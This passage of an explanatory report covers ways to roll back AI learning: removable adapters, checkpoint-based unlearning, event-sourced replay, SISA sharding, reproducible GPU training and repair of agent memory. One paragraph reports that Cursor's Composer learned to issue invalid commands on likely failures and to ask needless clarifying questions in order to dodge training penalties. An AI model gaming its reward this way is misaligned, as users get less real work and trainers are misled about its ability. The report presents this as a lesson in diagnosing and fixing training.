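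Removing an adapter undoes its training exactly if the base weights stayed frozen and no later training relied on the adapter. The one-weight model shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the base weight stays at 0 and an adapter for lesson A adds 5. The developer then trains a second adapter for lesson B while the first is switched on, and the second adapter learns −0.5. Switching off the first adapter leaves the model at −0.5, the same wrong answer as before.

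The developer could instead train each adapter on the base alone. The adapters would learn +5 and +2, and removing either would leave the other as trained. But with both on, the weight is 7, a value not produced or tested in either training run. As with feature flags, each added adapter doubles the number of combinations.

The shop therefore has to choose between being able to remove each night's training separately and letting it build on the previous night's. If it keeps training a single adapter every night, Monday's lesson is as hard to remove from the adapter as it would be from the full weights. If it trains a new adapter on the base model each night, it can remove Monday's adapter without affecting the others, but Friday's can't build on what the assistant learned on Thursday.

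The operator also needs to keep *W*₀. Some operators add *BA* into the base weights to make the model run faster. Subtracting it later may not restore *W*₀ exactly, because computers round the result of each calculation.

### Are changes to shared weights irreversible?

Konduru (2026) makes a stronger case for adapters in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*. The paper argues that changing a model's shared weights is "structurally irreversible", but that putting new behaviour in a removable part such as an adapter, which it calls "reversible behavioral learning", allows exact rollback.

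The experiments, from March 2026, mainly used two versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Konduru compared the probabilities that the original and altered models gave to possible outputs, using two measures. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is also zero for identical probabilities, but can't exceed about 0.693. A recoverability factor then expresses how much of the change a rollback has undone:

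recoverability = 1 − (KL divergence after rollback ÷ KL divergence before rollback).

A score of 1 means complete recovery and 0 means none.

In one experiment Konduru altered the shared weights directly, at three strengths, and kept no copy of the originals.

| Strength of the alteration | KL, smaller model | JS, smaller model | KL, larger model | JS, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.169 | 0.031 | 0.355 | 0.049 |
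| 0.01 | 6.347 | 0.574 | 8.780 | 0.655 |
| 0.05 | 14.747 | 0.688 | 15.581 | 0.691 |

At the greatest strength, the JS divergence between the altered models' outputs and the originals' was close to its maximum. Konduru gives all these cases a recoverability of 0. Removing an adapter, by contrast, left both divergences below one millionth and recoverability at 1.

The figures for altered weights show that changing a model's weights changes its behaviour, but they are weak evidence about whether the change can be reversed. Konduru explains that nothing was restored because there was no saved copy. The divergence after "rollback" was therefore the same as before it, and the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0.

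The claim of irreversibility no longer holds if the developer has a checkpoint. By Konduru's own proposition, identical weights run in the same way produce zero divergence, so loading a checkpoint would also score 1. The definition of irreversibility makes an exception for saved copies and retraining. Removing an adapter also depends on a saved copy, the untouched base weights. The experiment in effect compares a developer who kept the original weights with one who threw them away.

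The figures in the table also call for caution because they come from direct alterations to the weights. For ordinary further training, Konduru reports only that the divergence was above zero. The paper also gives conflicting results for the recoverability of altered weights. It is 0 in one comparison, but 30%, 40% and 10% in another for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Konduru describes these three results as a decline with size, although the middle model scored highest.

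Konduru's argument about selective reversal is stronger. Restoring a checkpoint from before Monday's training would also erase what the shop's assistant learned on Thursday, but separate adapters might preserve it. The experiments didn't test this because they excluded models with several adapters in use at once.

### Estimating a lesson's effect from an earlier checkpoint

Model State Arithmetic is a method for removing a lesson that the developer didn't keep separate. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, designed it to use the checkpoints that developers already save in case training crashes. It has three steps:

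1. Take a checkpoint, *C*, from before the model first saw the unwanted data.
2. Train a copy of *C* on the unwanted data alone. The resulting change in the weights is the forget vector, *v*.
3. Subtract a multiple of that change from the final model:

*w*_edited = *w*_final − α*v*.

The number α controls how much the method subtracts. If the developer has a sample of data worth keeping, the method can also add a multiple of the change that this data causes.

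In the one-weight example, the checkpoint is 0, training it on lesson A gives a forget vector of 5, and the final weight is 4.5. With α = 0.5, the result is

4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2,

which is exactly right. A full-strength subtraction would give −0.5 again. In a real model, later training weakens a lesson's effect by different amounts in different weights, so no single value of α is likely to suit all of them. This is why the method is an approximation.

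For a test called RESTOR, Rezaei and colleagues trained models, including two with 7 to 8 billion weights, on false statements about well-known people and other subjects, then tried to remove the effect. They scored the models by the percentage of 1,051 questions answered correctly.

| Model's condition | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the false statements | 64.80 | 49.76 |
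| Trained on them | 44.31 | 37.60 |
| After Model State Arithmetic, using the best checkpoint | 63.95 | 47.80 |
| After the best rival method | 49.19 | 40.25 |

The method recovered about 96% of the lost accuracy for Llama and 84% for OLMo. Even an OLMo checkpoint from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier in training gave 45.67%. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false statements change the weights in a distinctive way, which makes their effect easier to estimate.

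A second test, TOFU, was harder. The researchers taught OLMo facts about 200 fictional authors, then tried to make it forget 10% of them. They compared the result with a model that had never learned about that 10%. GPT-4o judged which reference answer each reply most resembled.

| Measure | Before removal | Model State Arithmetic | RMU, a rival method | Trained without those authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
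| No longer gives the taught answer about removed authors | 19% | 82% | 92% | 99% |
| Answers like the model trained without them | 14% | 45% | 8% | 99% |
| Still answers correctly about the other authors | 94% | 83% | 94% | 100% |

The 45% is the best result any checkpoint gave for OLMo. The paper also shows it as "100.0%", meaning relative to the best method tested. The comparison with 99% is somewhat harsh. A model that was not trained on information about an author has to invent an answer, and the 99% comes from comparing a model with its own invented answers. A second model trained on the same data might invent different ones. The drop from 94% to 83% on the other authors is harder to excuse, because the edited model lost knowledge it should have kept.

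RMU made the model forget more and damaged it less, but often left it refusing to answer questions about the authors whose data had been removed. Rezaei and colleagues point out that a refusal may reveal that someone removed the data. RMU may still be the better choice for a company that only needs certain facts to stop appearing. Model State Arithmetic comes closer to the goal of a rollback, which is to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on the data.

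The TOFU results may also be better than an operator could expect in practice, because Rezaei and colleagues chose α using a score that partly measured agreement with the model trained without the removed authors. They had that model for their experiment, but an operator who had one could use it instead of the approximation.

The choice of checkpoint also affects the result. On TOFU, using the oldest checkpoint reduced the share of correct answers about the other authors to 64%. When the unwanted data appeared twice in training, the method worked best with checkpoints from before the data first appeared. A developer therefore has to know when the data first entered training, and Rezaei and colleagues recommend keeping an index of this.

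They also tested whether the method could remove a lesson after further training. They taught a small Llama model about fictional authors, then trained it on about 20 million tokens of general web text, and the removal still worked about as well. But general web text has little to do with those authors. The experiment doesn't cover the harder case for the shop, where a lesson on Wednesday builds on Monday's refund policy.

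The University of Maryland's news release about the work, *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory*, likens the method to "a surgically precise rollback tool". The RESTOR results come fairly close to that description, but the TOFU results don't. The edited model is also new, so it needs testing again, whereas an operator who restores an old checkpoint can rely on the safety tests it passed. Rezaei and colleagues mention the risk of erasing useful safety behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains that this could happen because a model's safety training is in the same weights as everything else, with nothing to protect it.

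### How far deployed systems learn in use

Selective reversal matters most for models that keep learning after release, and few are known to do so. The clearest examples come from Cursor, which retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes an earlier and faster case. The Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a checkpoint, records which suggestions users accept, and trains the next checkpoint on the results. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

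The training signal is simple. In a simplified version, Tab earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so Tab does best by making suggestions only when that chance is above 25%. With this kind of training, Cursor produced a version that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

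Composer is an example of such a system learning the wrong lesson. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, such as a faulty request to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, and it began to edit code less often.

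Cursor rolled forward both times. It began to penalise invalid commands, and it changed the reward that had encouraged the unnecessary questions. This was probably sensible, because a model restored from an old checkpoint would have learned the same tricks again under the same rewards. An operator therefore has to repair the reward rules too, just as Anthropic had to repair the software around Claude.

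Frequent updates also make it harder to choose a checkpoint. If Composer changes every five hours and Cursor notices a problem after a week, there may have been

7 × 24 ÷ 5 ≈ 34

updates in between. A habit that grew gradually may have no obvious starting point, and each step further back discards more useful learning. Saving the checkpoints is the easy part. For a model with 8 billion weights, a full year of them would take about 28,000 gigabytes.

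Cursor also could not easily use the discarded week's data to restore the useful behaviour the model had learned from it. Its method works best when the model trains on data it produced itself, and most of that week's data would have come from versions Cursor had just withdrawn. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on another version's data makes the model more likely to take a behaviour too far.

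Other documented cases are also specialised. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* provides an open-source recipe for a similar cycle, in which users accept or reject code suggestions and an A/B test determines whether the retrained model replaces the old one. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature, made by the company MVTec, that lets factories adapt image-recognition software when production conditions change.

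By contrast, Wilf-Townsend found in December 2025 that no general-purpose models learned through everyday use, and OpenAI was still replacing one numbered release with another in November 2026. Frozen weights have an advantage, according to Transformer, because malicious users could otherwise easily teach a model to be racist. Gradient Flow argues that teams need good answers about rollback, among other things, before they let a deployed model routinely alter itself. It expects such learning to appear first in busy, valuable services with clear feedback, which describes Tab well. The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* suggests that broader learning in the weights could arrive sooner than many people assume if existing techniques work at a larger scale.

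Wilf-Townsend also considers models that learn separately from each user. There could then be at least as many models as users, and each would need its own rollback. For a million users of a model with 8 billion weights, saving one full checkpoint per user would take 16 million gigabytes. Storing each user's learning in an adapter with 0.4% as many weights would reduce the total to about 64,000 gigabytes, and the provider could reset one user's model without affecting anyone else's.

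## Can a past or corrected state be rebuilt from a log of changes?

A system can rebuild a past state, or the state it would have reached without a mistake, if it has kept a complete log of its changes and can rerun them with the same results. Programmers call this event sourcing. The web shop could apply it to training to remove Monday's refund lesson exactly. Replaying training exactly with some examples removed has worked on models with up to 2.8 billion weights, though it often takes almost as long as the original training.

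### The event log

Most programs keep only their current state. When a customer moves, for example, the program overwrites the old address with the new one. *Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) describes systems that also record every change as an event, in order, and keep the events for as long as the state itself. One of its examples is a system that tracks two ships.

| Event in the log | King Roy is now | Prince Trevor is now |
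|---|---|---|
| King Roy leaves San Francisco | At sea | Not yet recorded |
| Prince Trevor arrives in Los Angeles | At sea | In Los Angeles |
| King Roy arrives in Hong Kong | In Hong Kong | In Los Angeles |

An ordinary program would store only the positions in the last row. With the log, an operator can throw those positions away and rebuild them by running every event again from an empty state. To find out where the ships were on an earlier date, the operator stops the replay at that date. If King Roy went to Vancouver, the operator can correct the third event and replay the log to get the right positions.

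Replaying many years of events is slow, so systems also save snapshots. Fowler describes a system that takes a snapshot every night. If it crashes during the day, it loads the snapshot and replays only that day's events. Correcting a mistake works the same way, but needs a snapshot from before the mistake.

Rebuilding a state from a log depends on every change going through the log. If an employee edits the database directly, the next replay will leave that edit out without warning.

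If the shop had used event sourcing and logged each customer's order and delivery address, it could have corrected the delivery-charge calculation on Tuesday morning, loaded Monday night's snapshot and replayed the four hundred orders. That would have made every order readable, with the right charge. The replay would have had to skip the card payments, or customers would have paid twice.

### Which events can be reversed

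When a mistake is only a few events old, reversing those events may be quicker than replaying everything since the last snapshot. Whether they can be reversed depends on what information they record. Fowler compares two ways of recording the same deposit.

| Event | Balance before | Balance after | Can the event alone be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $10 to the account | $100 | $110 | Yes, by subtracting $10 |
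| Set the account to $110 | $100 | $110 | No, because the event doesn't mention the $100 |

An event that replaces an account balance can be reversed if the system saves the old balance with it. Sometimes the system has to save much more than one number. In Fowler's shipping program, all cargo on a ship that enters a Canadian port is marked as having been in Canada. If an arrival in Vancouver turns out to be an error, the program can't clear the mark from everything on board, because some of the cargo may have visited Canada earlier. It needs to have saved the previous mark for each item.

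Even "add $10" is safe to reverse on its own only if no later event depended on the balance. Suppose the bank pays 10% interest after the deposit:

100 + 10 = 110, and then 110 × 1.1 = 121.

Suppose an account holding $100 receives a mistaken $10 deposit and then earns 10% interest, bringing it to $121. Subtracting the $10 leaves $111, but without the deposit the account would have held $110. The extra dollar is interest on the mistaken deposit. Subtracting one lesson from a model's weights goes wrong for the same reason. Fowler's procedure is to reverse the later events, reverse the wrong one, and then run the later events again. Loading a snapshot from before the error and replaying only the correct events gives the same result, so events don't strictly have to be reversible.

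### When the program has changed

A replay can give a different result if the program has changed since the events happened. Sometimes this is the purpose, as when a team fixes a bug and replays the old events through the corrected version so that the program's internal records become what they would have been without the bug.

Replaying a log is harder when the old program was correct at the time but the rules have since changed. In Fowler's example, a company charges $10 until 18 November and $15 afterwards. If the program stores only the current price, a replay in December will overcharge everyone who bought something in October. The program therefore has to keep the old rules and the dates on which they applied. If one of those old rules also contained a bug, the team may need both the original rule and a corrected version. Fowler advises avoiding this complication unless it is really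 necessary.

Information from outside the system causes a similar problem. If an event on 5 December used that day's exchange rate from a bank, the system must use the same rate when it replays the event on 20 December. Unless the bank can reliably supply past rates, the system has to save each rate it receives.

The format of the events changes too. Overeem, Spoor and colleagues interviewed 25 engineers about 19 event-sourced systems for *An empirical characterization of event sourced systems and their schema evolution* (2021). One engineer said of changing the format, "we dreaded the upgrading". Teams usually treat the log as permanent, so they can't convert it as freely as an ordinary database. Some convert each old event when the program reads it (upcasting), and others copy the whole log into a new format. Ten engineers also complained that rebuilding state was slow, and one preferred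 to schedule rebuilds for weekends.

A permanent log can also conflict with privacy law, which may require a company to delete someone's personal information on request. Some of the systems rewrite old events to remove it. Another keeps personal information in a separate store and fills in default values during a replay if the information has been deleted.

### Why it is hard to start later

Fowler recommends building in event sourcing from the start if the system has a reasonable chance of needing to replay corrected events, because adding it later is very hard. A new log can't contain changes from before it existed. Programmers also have to find every part of the program that changes data directly and make it create an event instead.

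One engineer whom Overeem and colleagues interviewed prefers to start without event sourcing and introduce it once the team understands the business well. This avoids filling a permanent log with events based on early misunderstandings. The approach is sensible and saves effort, but the team can't correct early mistakes by replay. At best, it can take a snapshot when it starts the log, which becomes the earliest point it can return to.

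### Replaying a model's training

Training also turns a sequence of inputs into a state, and for some simple models the inputs work like "add $10". A spam filter, for example, may consist mainly of word counts. If it has counted the word "refund" 120 times and someone deletes an e-mail that contained it three times, the correct count is 117. Subtracting all of the e-mail's words in this way leaves the filter as it would be if the e-mail had never arrived. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Cao and Yang made the first proposal for removing data from trained models, and it relied on sums of this kind. What a neural network has learned from particular data can't be subtracted like this, so removing it exactly generally requires replaying the training without that data.

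To replay training, a developer needs the examples, their order and grouping, the random choices made during training, and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The final weights depend on all of these.

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system that records all of these. The model processes examples in small groups, called microbatches, and usually adjusts its weights after several microbatches. The system writes a 32-byte record for each microbatch.

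| What the record contains | Bytes | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A short code computed from the examples' identifiers | 8 | To check that the right examples are in the right order |
| Random seed | 8 | To repeat the same random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | To move the weights by the same amount |
| Number of the training step | 4 | To apply the microbatch to the same update |
| Length of the microbatch | 2 | To check its size |
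| Flags | 2 | To mark where an update takes place |
| Checksum | 4 | To detect a damaged record |

A separate list contains the full identifiers in order. To remove some examples, the system goes through these steps:

1. It finds the first training step that used any of them.
2. It loads the latest checkpoint from before that step, including the optimizer state.
3. It makes a copy of the training data without the unwanted examples.
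4. It repeats the training with the recorded order, seeds and learning rates. Wherever an unwanted example used to be, it inserts a dummy example with a weight of zero, which adds nothing to the loss.

The dummy keeps every other example in its original place. It resembles the default values that replace deleted personal information in an event log.

Abdullah X tested this on three language models. For each model, one run kept the unwanted examples in the data but gave them zero weight, and another used a copy of the data with those examples deleted. The two runs produced bit-for-bit identical model weights and optimizer state. Replaying the training without removing anything also reproduced the original result exactly.

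| Model | Weights compared | Examples removed | Original training | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 162 million | 5%, chosen at random | 370 seconds | 311 seconds |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.78 billion | 5%, chosen at random | 3,183 seconds | 3,136 seconds |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50 billion | 400 of 4,000 | 1,723 seconds | 1,715 seconds |

The log takes up little space. For Pythia 2.8B, the records and the list of identifiers came to 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037% of the 11.1 gigabytes in a single checkpoint. They are small because they describe how to recompute each change to the weights, whereas Graves and colleagues' subtraction method has to save the change itself. The checkpoints take up most of the storage, and Abdullah X doesn't give a total for them.

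The two matching runs used mostly the same code, so comparing them wouldn't reveal a bug that affected both. The experiment also provides little evidence about forgetting, because the Llama model seems to have learned few of the facts about fictional authors that it was supposed to learn. It assigned an average probability of only 0.17 to the right answers about the authors it was meant to remember, compared with 0.88 for a reference model from the benchmark. Its scores hardly changed after the removal, probably because it had little to forget.

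Exact replay guarantees that the removed examples contributed nothing to the training it repeated. The model may still have learned the same facts from other documents. The text may also survive in backups, and any checkpoint saved after the model was trained on it still reflects it. The list of identifiers can itself be a privacy problem if it contains, for example, customers' e-mail addresses.

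### What "trained without this data" means

Suppose a developer trains a model on eight examples in two groups of four, and later wants to remove example 3. There are at least three reasonable ways to repeat the training.

| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a dummy | 1, 2, dummy, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Leave a smaller group | 1, 2, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Repack the examples | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 |

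All three methods train the model on the same seven examples, but they can produce different weights. Repacking moves example 5 into an earlier update. A smaller group contains the right examples, but its size may change how the computer rounds the results. In Abdullah X's tests on Pythia 160M, neither alternative ever produced the same weights as the dummy method.

If the developer averages the loss over each group of examples, removing one of four raises the influence of each remaining example from a quarter to a third. Abdullah X adds the losses instead, so the remaining examples keep their original influence. If every example in an update has been removed, the system skips that update. Running it could still change the weights, because the optimizer's running averages carry over from earlier steps.

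The dummy method gives the model that the original training run would have produced if it had ignored the example. Repacking comes closer to a fresh training run by someone who never had the example. Either should be acceptable for a rollback, since both remove the example's contribution. But a company that promises "exact" removal should specify which method it means, and auditors need to check it using the same method.

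### How much training has to be repeated

The cost of a replay depends mainly on when the model first saw the unwanted data. Four removals from Pythia 160M illustrate this.

| Removed examples | Number | Share of the training steps repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 20 | 100% |
| In the middle | 203 | 80.3% |
| Late in training | 203 | 40.8% |
| Scattered at random | 1,013 | 100% |

Removing 20 early examples took more than twice as many steps as removing 203 late ones, because every step after the first affected one has to be repeated, however few examples are removed.

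If the examples are scattered at random, there is a simple formula for the expected cost. Imagine the training run as a line with *m* marks on it, one for each place where an unwanted example appeared. The marks divide the line into *m* + 1 pieces, which are equally long on average. The developer can keep only the piece before the first mark, so the expected share to repeat is about

1 − 1/(*m* + 1) = *m*/(*m* + 1).

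Removing unwanted examples by replay means repeating an average of 50% of the training for one example, 95.2% for 20, and 99.9% for 1,013, the number in the Pythia 2.8B test. In that test, the first unwanted example appeared at step 2 of about 1,270, so the replay started from the beginning and saved only 47 seconds.

These figures assume a checkpoint immediately before the first unwanted example. With fewer checkpoints, the developer has to go back further. The figures also assume that the model is trained on each example once. If it goes through the dataset five times, as Llama did, every example appears in the first fifth of training, so the developer has to repeat at least 80% of the training.

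The shop is in a better position because all the conversations about 60-day refunds that it first needs to remove come from Monday night's training. It can load Sunday's checkpoint, repeat Monday's training without them, and then repeat the four later nights. If each night's training takes two hours, the replay takes ten hours, no matter how many years of training came before Sunday.

### When later data depends on the mistake

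The assistant's later conversations with customers create a further problem. From Tuesday to Friday, it promised them 60 days too, and the shop used those conversations for its nightly training. If the replay removes only Monday's examples, the assistant will learn the 60-day promise again on Tuesday night.

The shop therefore also has to find and remove the later conversations that repeat the promise. This doesn't lengthen the replay, which already covers all four nights. But the search has to be thorough, and some effects are hard to find. For example, a customer who expected a 60-day refund may have bought two coats and asked about the second without mentioning refunds.

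No log contains the conversations customers would have had with a correct assistant, either. The shop could drop the faulty conversations, or perhaps correct the promise, but it would still be training on what customers said to the faulty version. This matters more for companies such as Cursor, whose training method works best on data from the model being trained. Event logs have the same limitation whenever people act on a wrong result. This limitation didn't affect Abdullah X's tests because they used fixed collections of text.

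### Splitting the training in advance

An older approach reduces retraining by limiting how far each example's influence can spread. *Machine Unlearning* (2019), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, called it SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer divides the data into separate parts, called shards, and trains a different model on each, with no information passing between the models during training. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and combines their outputs.

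The developer divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving the model's weights before each addition. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from the weights saved before its slice was added.

With ten equal shards, removing one example affects at most a tenth of the training. If *m* examples are scattered at random, each shard has a 0.9^*m* chance of containing none of them, so the expected share of models that need retraining is

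1 − 0.9^*m*.

| Number of scattered examples | Expected share to repeat, single model | Expected share of models affected, ten shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 20 | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| 203 | 99.5% | Almost 100% |

The slices reduce the work a little further, because retraining for each affected model can start partway through. But SISA loses most of its advantage when the unwanted examples are spread over many shards. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* makes the same criticism of how SISA handles simultaneous requests.

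SISA also has drawbacks when nobody wants to remove anything. Each of the ten models learns from only a tenth of the data, and the operator has to run all ten for every answer. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* found that SISA works well on simple tasks, but that on complex ones developers need to combine it with other techniques, such as starting from an already trained model, to limit the loss of accuracy.

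Researchers still use SISA for smaller models. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to remove a whole category from image-recognition models. For language models, Abdullah X cites newer methods that still separate the training data but don't train a full model on each part. One of these, S3T, divides the data among small added components, much as the shop might train a separate adapter each night.

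### Repeating training on many machines

Abdullah X's tests ran on a single GPU, the kind of chip that most developers use for training, and with a fixed set of software. The largest models train on thousands of GPUs, which makes exact repetition harder because computers round the results of additions. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in the usual 32-bit arithmetic:

(100,000,000 + 0.000001) − 100,000,000 = 0,

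but

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 0.000001 = 0.000001.

In the first line, rounding removes the small number because it is too small to change the large one. During training, many parts of a GPU add their results to the same total, often in whatever order they finish. That order may differ between runs, and adding more GPUs creates more ways for it to change.

Developers can force a fixed order, but some processors then have to wait for others. Qiang and colleagues report that this lowers the speed of the backward pass of attention, an important part of training, by up to 37.9%. A better schedule made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast while keeping the order fixed. They expect the slowdown to be small for most other operations in training.

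A fixed order on one machine doesn't guarantee the same result on another. PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) notes that exact results generally don't carry over between types of chip. Fowler's problem with changed program code therefore applies to training too. A company that wants to replay this year's training in five years would have to keep this year's software and probably some of its hardware.

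Two recent projects remove much of this dependence on hardware. In the more extensive test, *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs for about four weeks, using a method that lets anyone repeat any single step on one ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. The order of the data depends only on a seed and the list of source files, so it doesn't change with the number of GPUs. To repeat a step, the computer works through each GPU's share in turn and adds the results in the order the cluster used. Donaghy and colleagues have published all the training data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

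This made training about five times slower than with an ordinary, well-optimised version of PyTorch. Because of the slowdown, they had to use far less data than was used to train comparable models, and theirs scored lower on standard tests.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids rounding errors in the sums instead of fixing the order of addition. It uses 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a GPU can often add their products exactly. The system checks which sums the GPU can compute exactly and uses slower, exact arithmetic for the rest. Because nothing is rounded until the end, the order doesn't affect the result.

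In tests on a model with 8 billion weights, training gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and also when the researchers moved a run between one, two and four GPUs. Without the exact sums, the run began to diverge after the first move. On larger inputs, the method made training 11.8% to 60.5% slower than similar 4-bit training that doesn't guarantee identical results. The tests of exactness lasted only 200 steps and used at most four GPUs, so they are weaker evidence about long training runs than OPEN-1B is.

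Weaker guarantees of reproducibility slow training less. Rhyner and colleagues cite a reported slowdown of 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core, which can repeat a run exactly on the same arrangement of the same hardware. That guarantee would be enough for a company that wanted to replay last week's training on the same cluster.

Some companies already have other reasons to make training repeatable. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made training repeatable for its main models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a minimal loss of speed. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes how engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, compare runs bit by bit to find faults in large-scale training. Repeatable training can also help a customer check whether an outside company trained a model as agreed. *ReplayAudit* (2026) exactly reproduced all 2,100 training steps it tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion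 weights.

Checking a training run is easier than correcting one, however. Donaghy and colleagues can divide the work among many volunteers, because each one starts from a published checkpoint and repeats a different part of the run. A developer who removes an example can't use any of the checkpoints saved after the model first saw it. Each step has to wait for the corrected result of the step before. For OPEN-1B, which took 27.8 days to train, removing one randomly placed example would mean repeating

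27.8 × 0.5 ≈ 14 days

of training on average, on the same 48 GPUs. Removing 20 would take about 26 days.

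## Can an agent's memory be rolled back without breaking the agent?

An agent's external memory is much easier to roll back than its weights, because it consists of separate records that an operator can read, copy and delete. If the system has saved a snapshot, the operator can restore the whole memory exactly. Removing one false memory and keeping the rest is harder, because the agent may already have used it to write others. The restored memory also has to work with the model that reads it and the index used to search it.

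### How an agent's memory changes

External memory is the part of an AI system most like a database. Both contain records that change with daily use and usually outlast the version of the system that wrote them. But programmers decide in advance what a database can store and in what form, whereas an agent often decides this itself and writes its memories in ordinary language.

A typical agent picks out facts from a conversation and saves them as notes, which it sometimes merges into a summary. When the same user returns, the system searches the memory for relevant entries and adds them to the model's input. If the user says something new, the agent may rewrite an old entry or add a new one. According to Ding and colleagues, some systems "forget" by lowering the priority of entries they rarely use, so an entry that seems gone can still turn up in response to the right question.

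Users may not know what an agent has saved, and they can't ask for the removal of a false note they don't know about. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real ChatGPT memory entries, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking.

### A false note and its consequences

Suppose that on Monday a customer called Marta asks the shop's assistant for a coat without wool because her sister is allergic to it, and the assistant misunderstands.

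| Day | What the assistant writes | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Note: Marta is allergic to wool | The conversation, which it misread |
| Tuesday | Summary: Marta lives in Porto, takes size 40 and avoids wool | Monday's note and two older notes, both correct |
| Wednesday | Rule: show Marta only synthetic coats | Tuesday's summary |

On Thursday Marta asks why she never sees any wool coats, and an employee deletes Monday's note. Nothing changes, because the summary and the rule are still in the memory. A search for "wool" would find the summary but not the rule, which doesn't contain the word.

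The employee could restore Sunday's snapshot, which would remove all three entries but also everything else the assistant has learned since, such as a new delivery address that Marta gave on Tuesday. To keep the address, the employee has to delete the note and the rule, and rewrite the summary from the two correct notes. That is easy with three entries, but with thousands the employee would need a record of which entries the assistant used to write which others.

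### Tracing what came from a false note

Most memory systems don't trace these connections. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six of them on records of agents' past work. They deleted or corrected some of the original entries, or changed a tool that the entries described. Agents could still retrieve 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries, depending on the system and the type of change, and at least 92.4% of the agents' later actions used invalid information. The six systems weren't designed to trace derived entries, so these figures reflect a missing feature more than a malfunction.

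Zhao, Dai and colleagues propose a repair in four steps:

1. Follow the recorded links from the false entry to everything derived from it, and withdraw all of it at once.
2. Write a replacement for each withdrawn entry that still has enough valid material behind it.
3. Test each replacement.
4. Put back only the replacements that pass and whose own sources are also in order.

In Marta's case, the system would withdraw the note, the summary and the rule. It would then rewrite the summary from the two older notes but not restore the rule, which no longer has any support.

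This method reduced the use of invalid entries to zero, but only because it withdraws every linked entry before starting the repair, so the share of entries it restored is more informative. In ToolBench, a set of tasks involving software tools, it restored 22.4% of the entries it had considered repairable after deletions. It restored 45.1% after corrections, where the system had a true fact to replace the false one. In MemoryArena, which tests memory over many sessions, it restored only 5.1% after deletions, and attempting every possible repair would have raised that to just 5.5%. An agent may therefore lose much of what it had worked out, even if the operator wanted to remove only one entry.

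The method also depends on nearly complete records, because one missing link can hide a whole chain of later entries. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected entries stayed in use. When they removed 5%, 61.8% did.

Some agents also train an adapter on their past work, so unwanted material can remain in the adapter's weights as well as in the stored memory. In a test with one such adapter, repairing just the memory raised a score for how well the adapter suppressed the unwanted material only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Repairing both the memory and the adapter raised it to 86.4%.

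Ideally, the agent would notice on its own that a changed fact affects others. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 invented histories. In one kind of question, a user says that a certain change in their health would mean switching to a particular medicine, and later reports that change. The agent has to work out which medicine the user now takes. Six memory systems answered correctly 3% of the time on average. In another kind, a change makes an old fact uncertain, and the agent should say so. The systems did this 1% of the time.

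Those averages come from GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. It did almost as badly when it received the whole conversation without a memory system, so memory was only part of the problem. The best combination was Claude Opus 4.7 with a single text file for its notes. On a smaller set of histories, it scored 32% on the first kind of question and 59% on the second, at about 70 times the cost.

Opus did better because it wrote down what each fact depended on. When something a fact depended on changed, Opus looked for the dependent notes and updated them. The same model scored close to zero with two other memory systems, which split its notes into small separate facts and lost the wording about what each fact depended on. The shop could also record these dependencies, since "avoids wool because of the allergy noted on Monday" is easier to correct than "avoids wool".

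### Restoring the whole memory with ChronoMem

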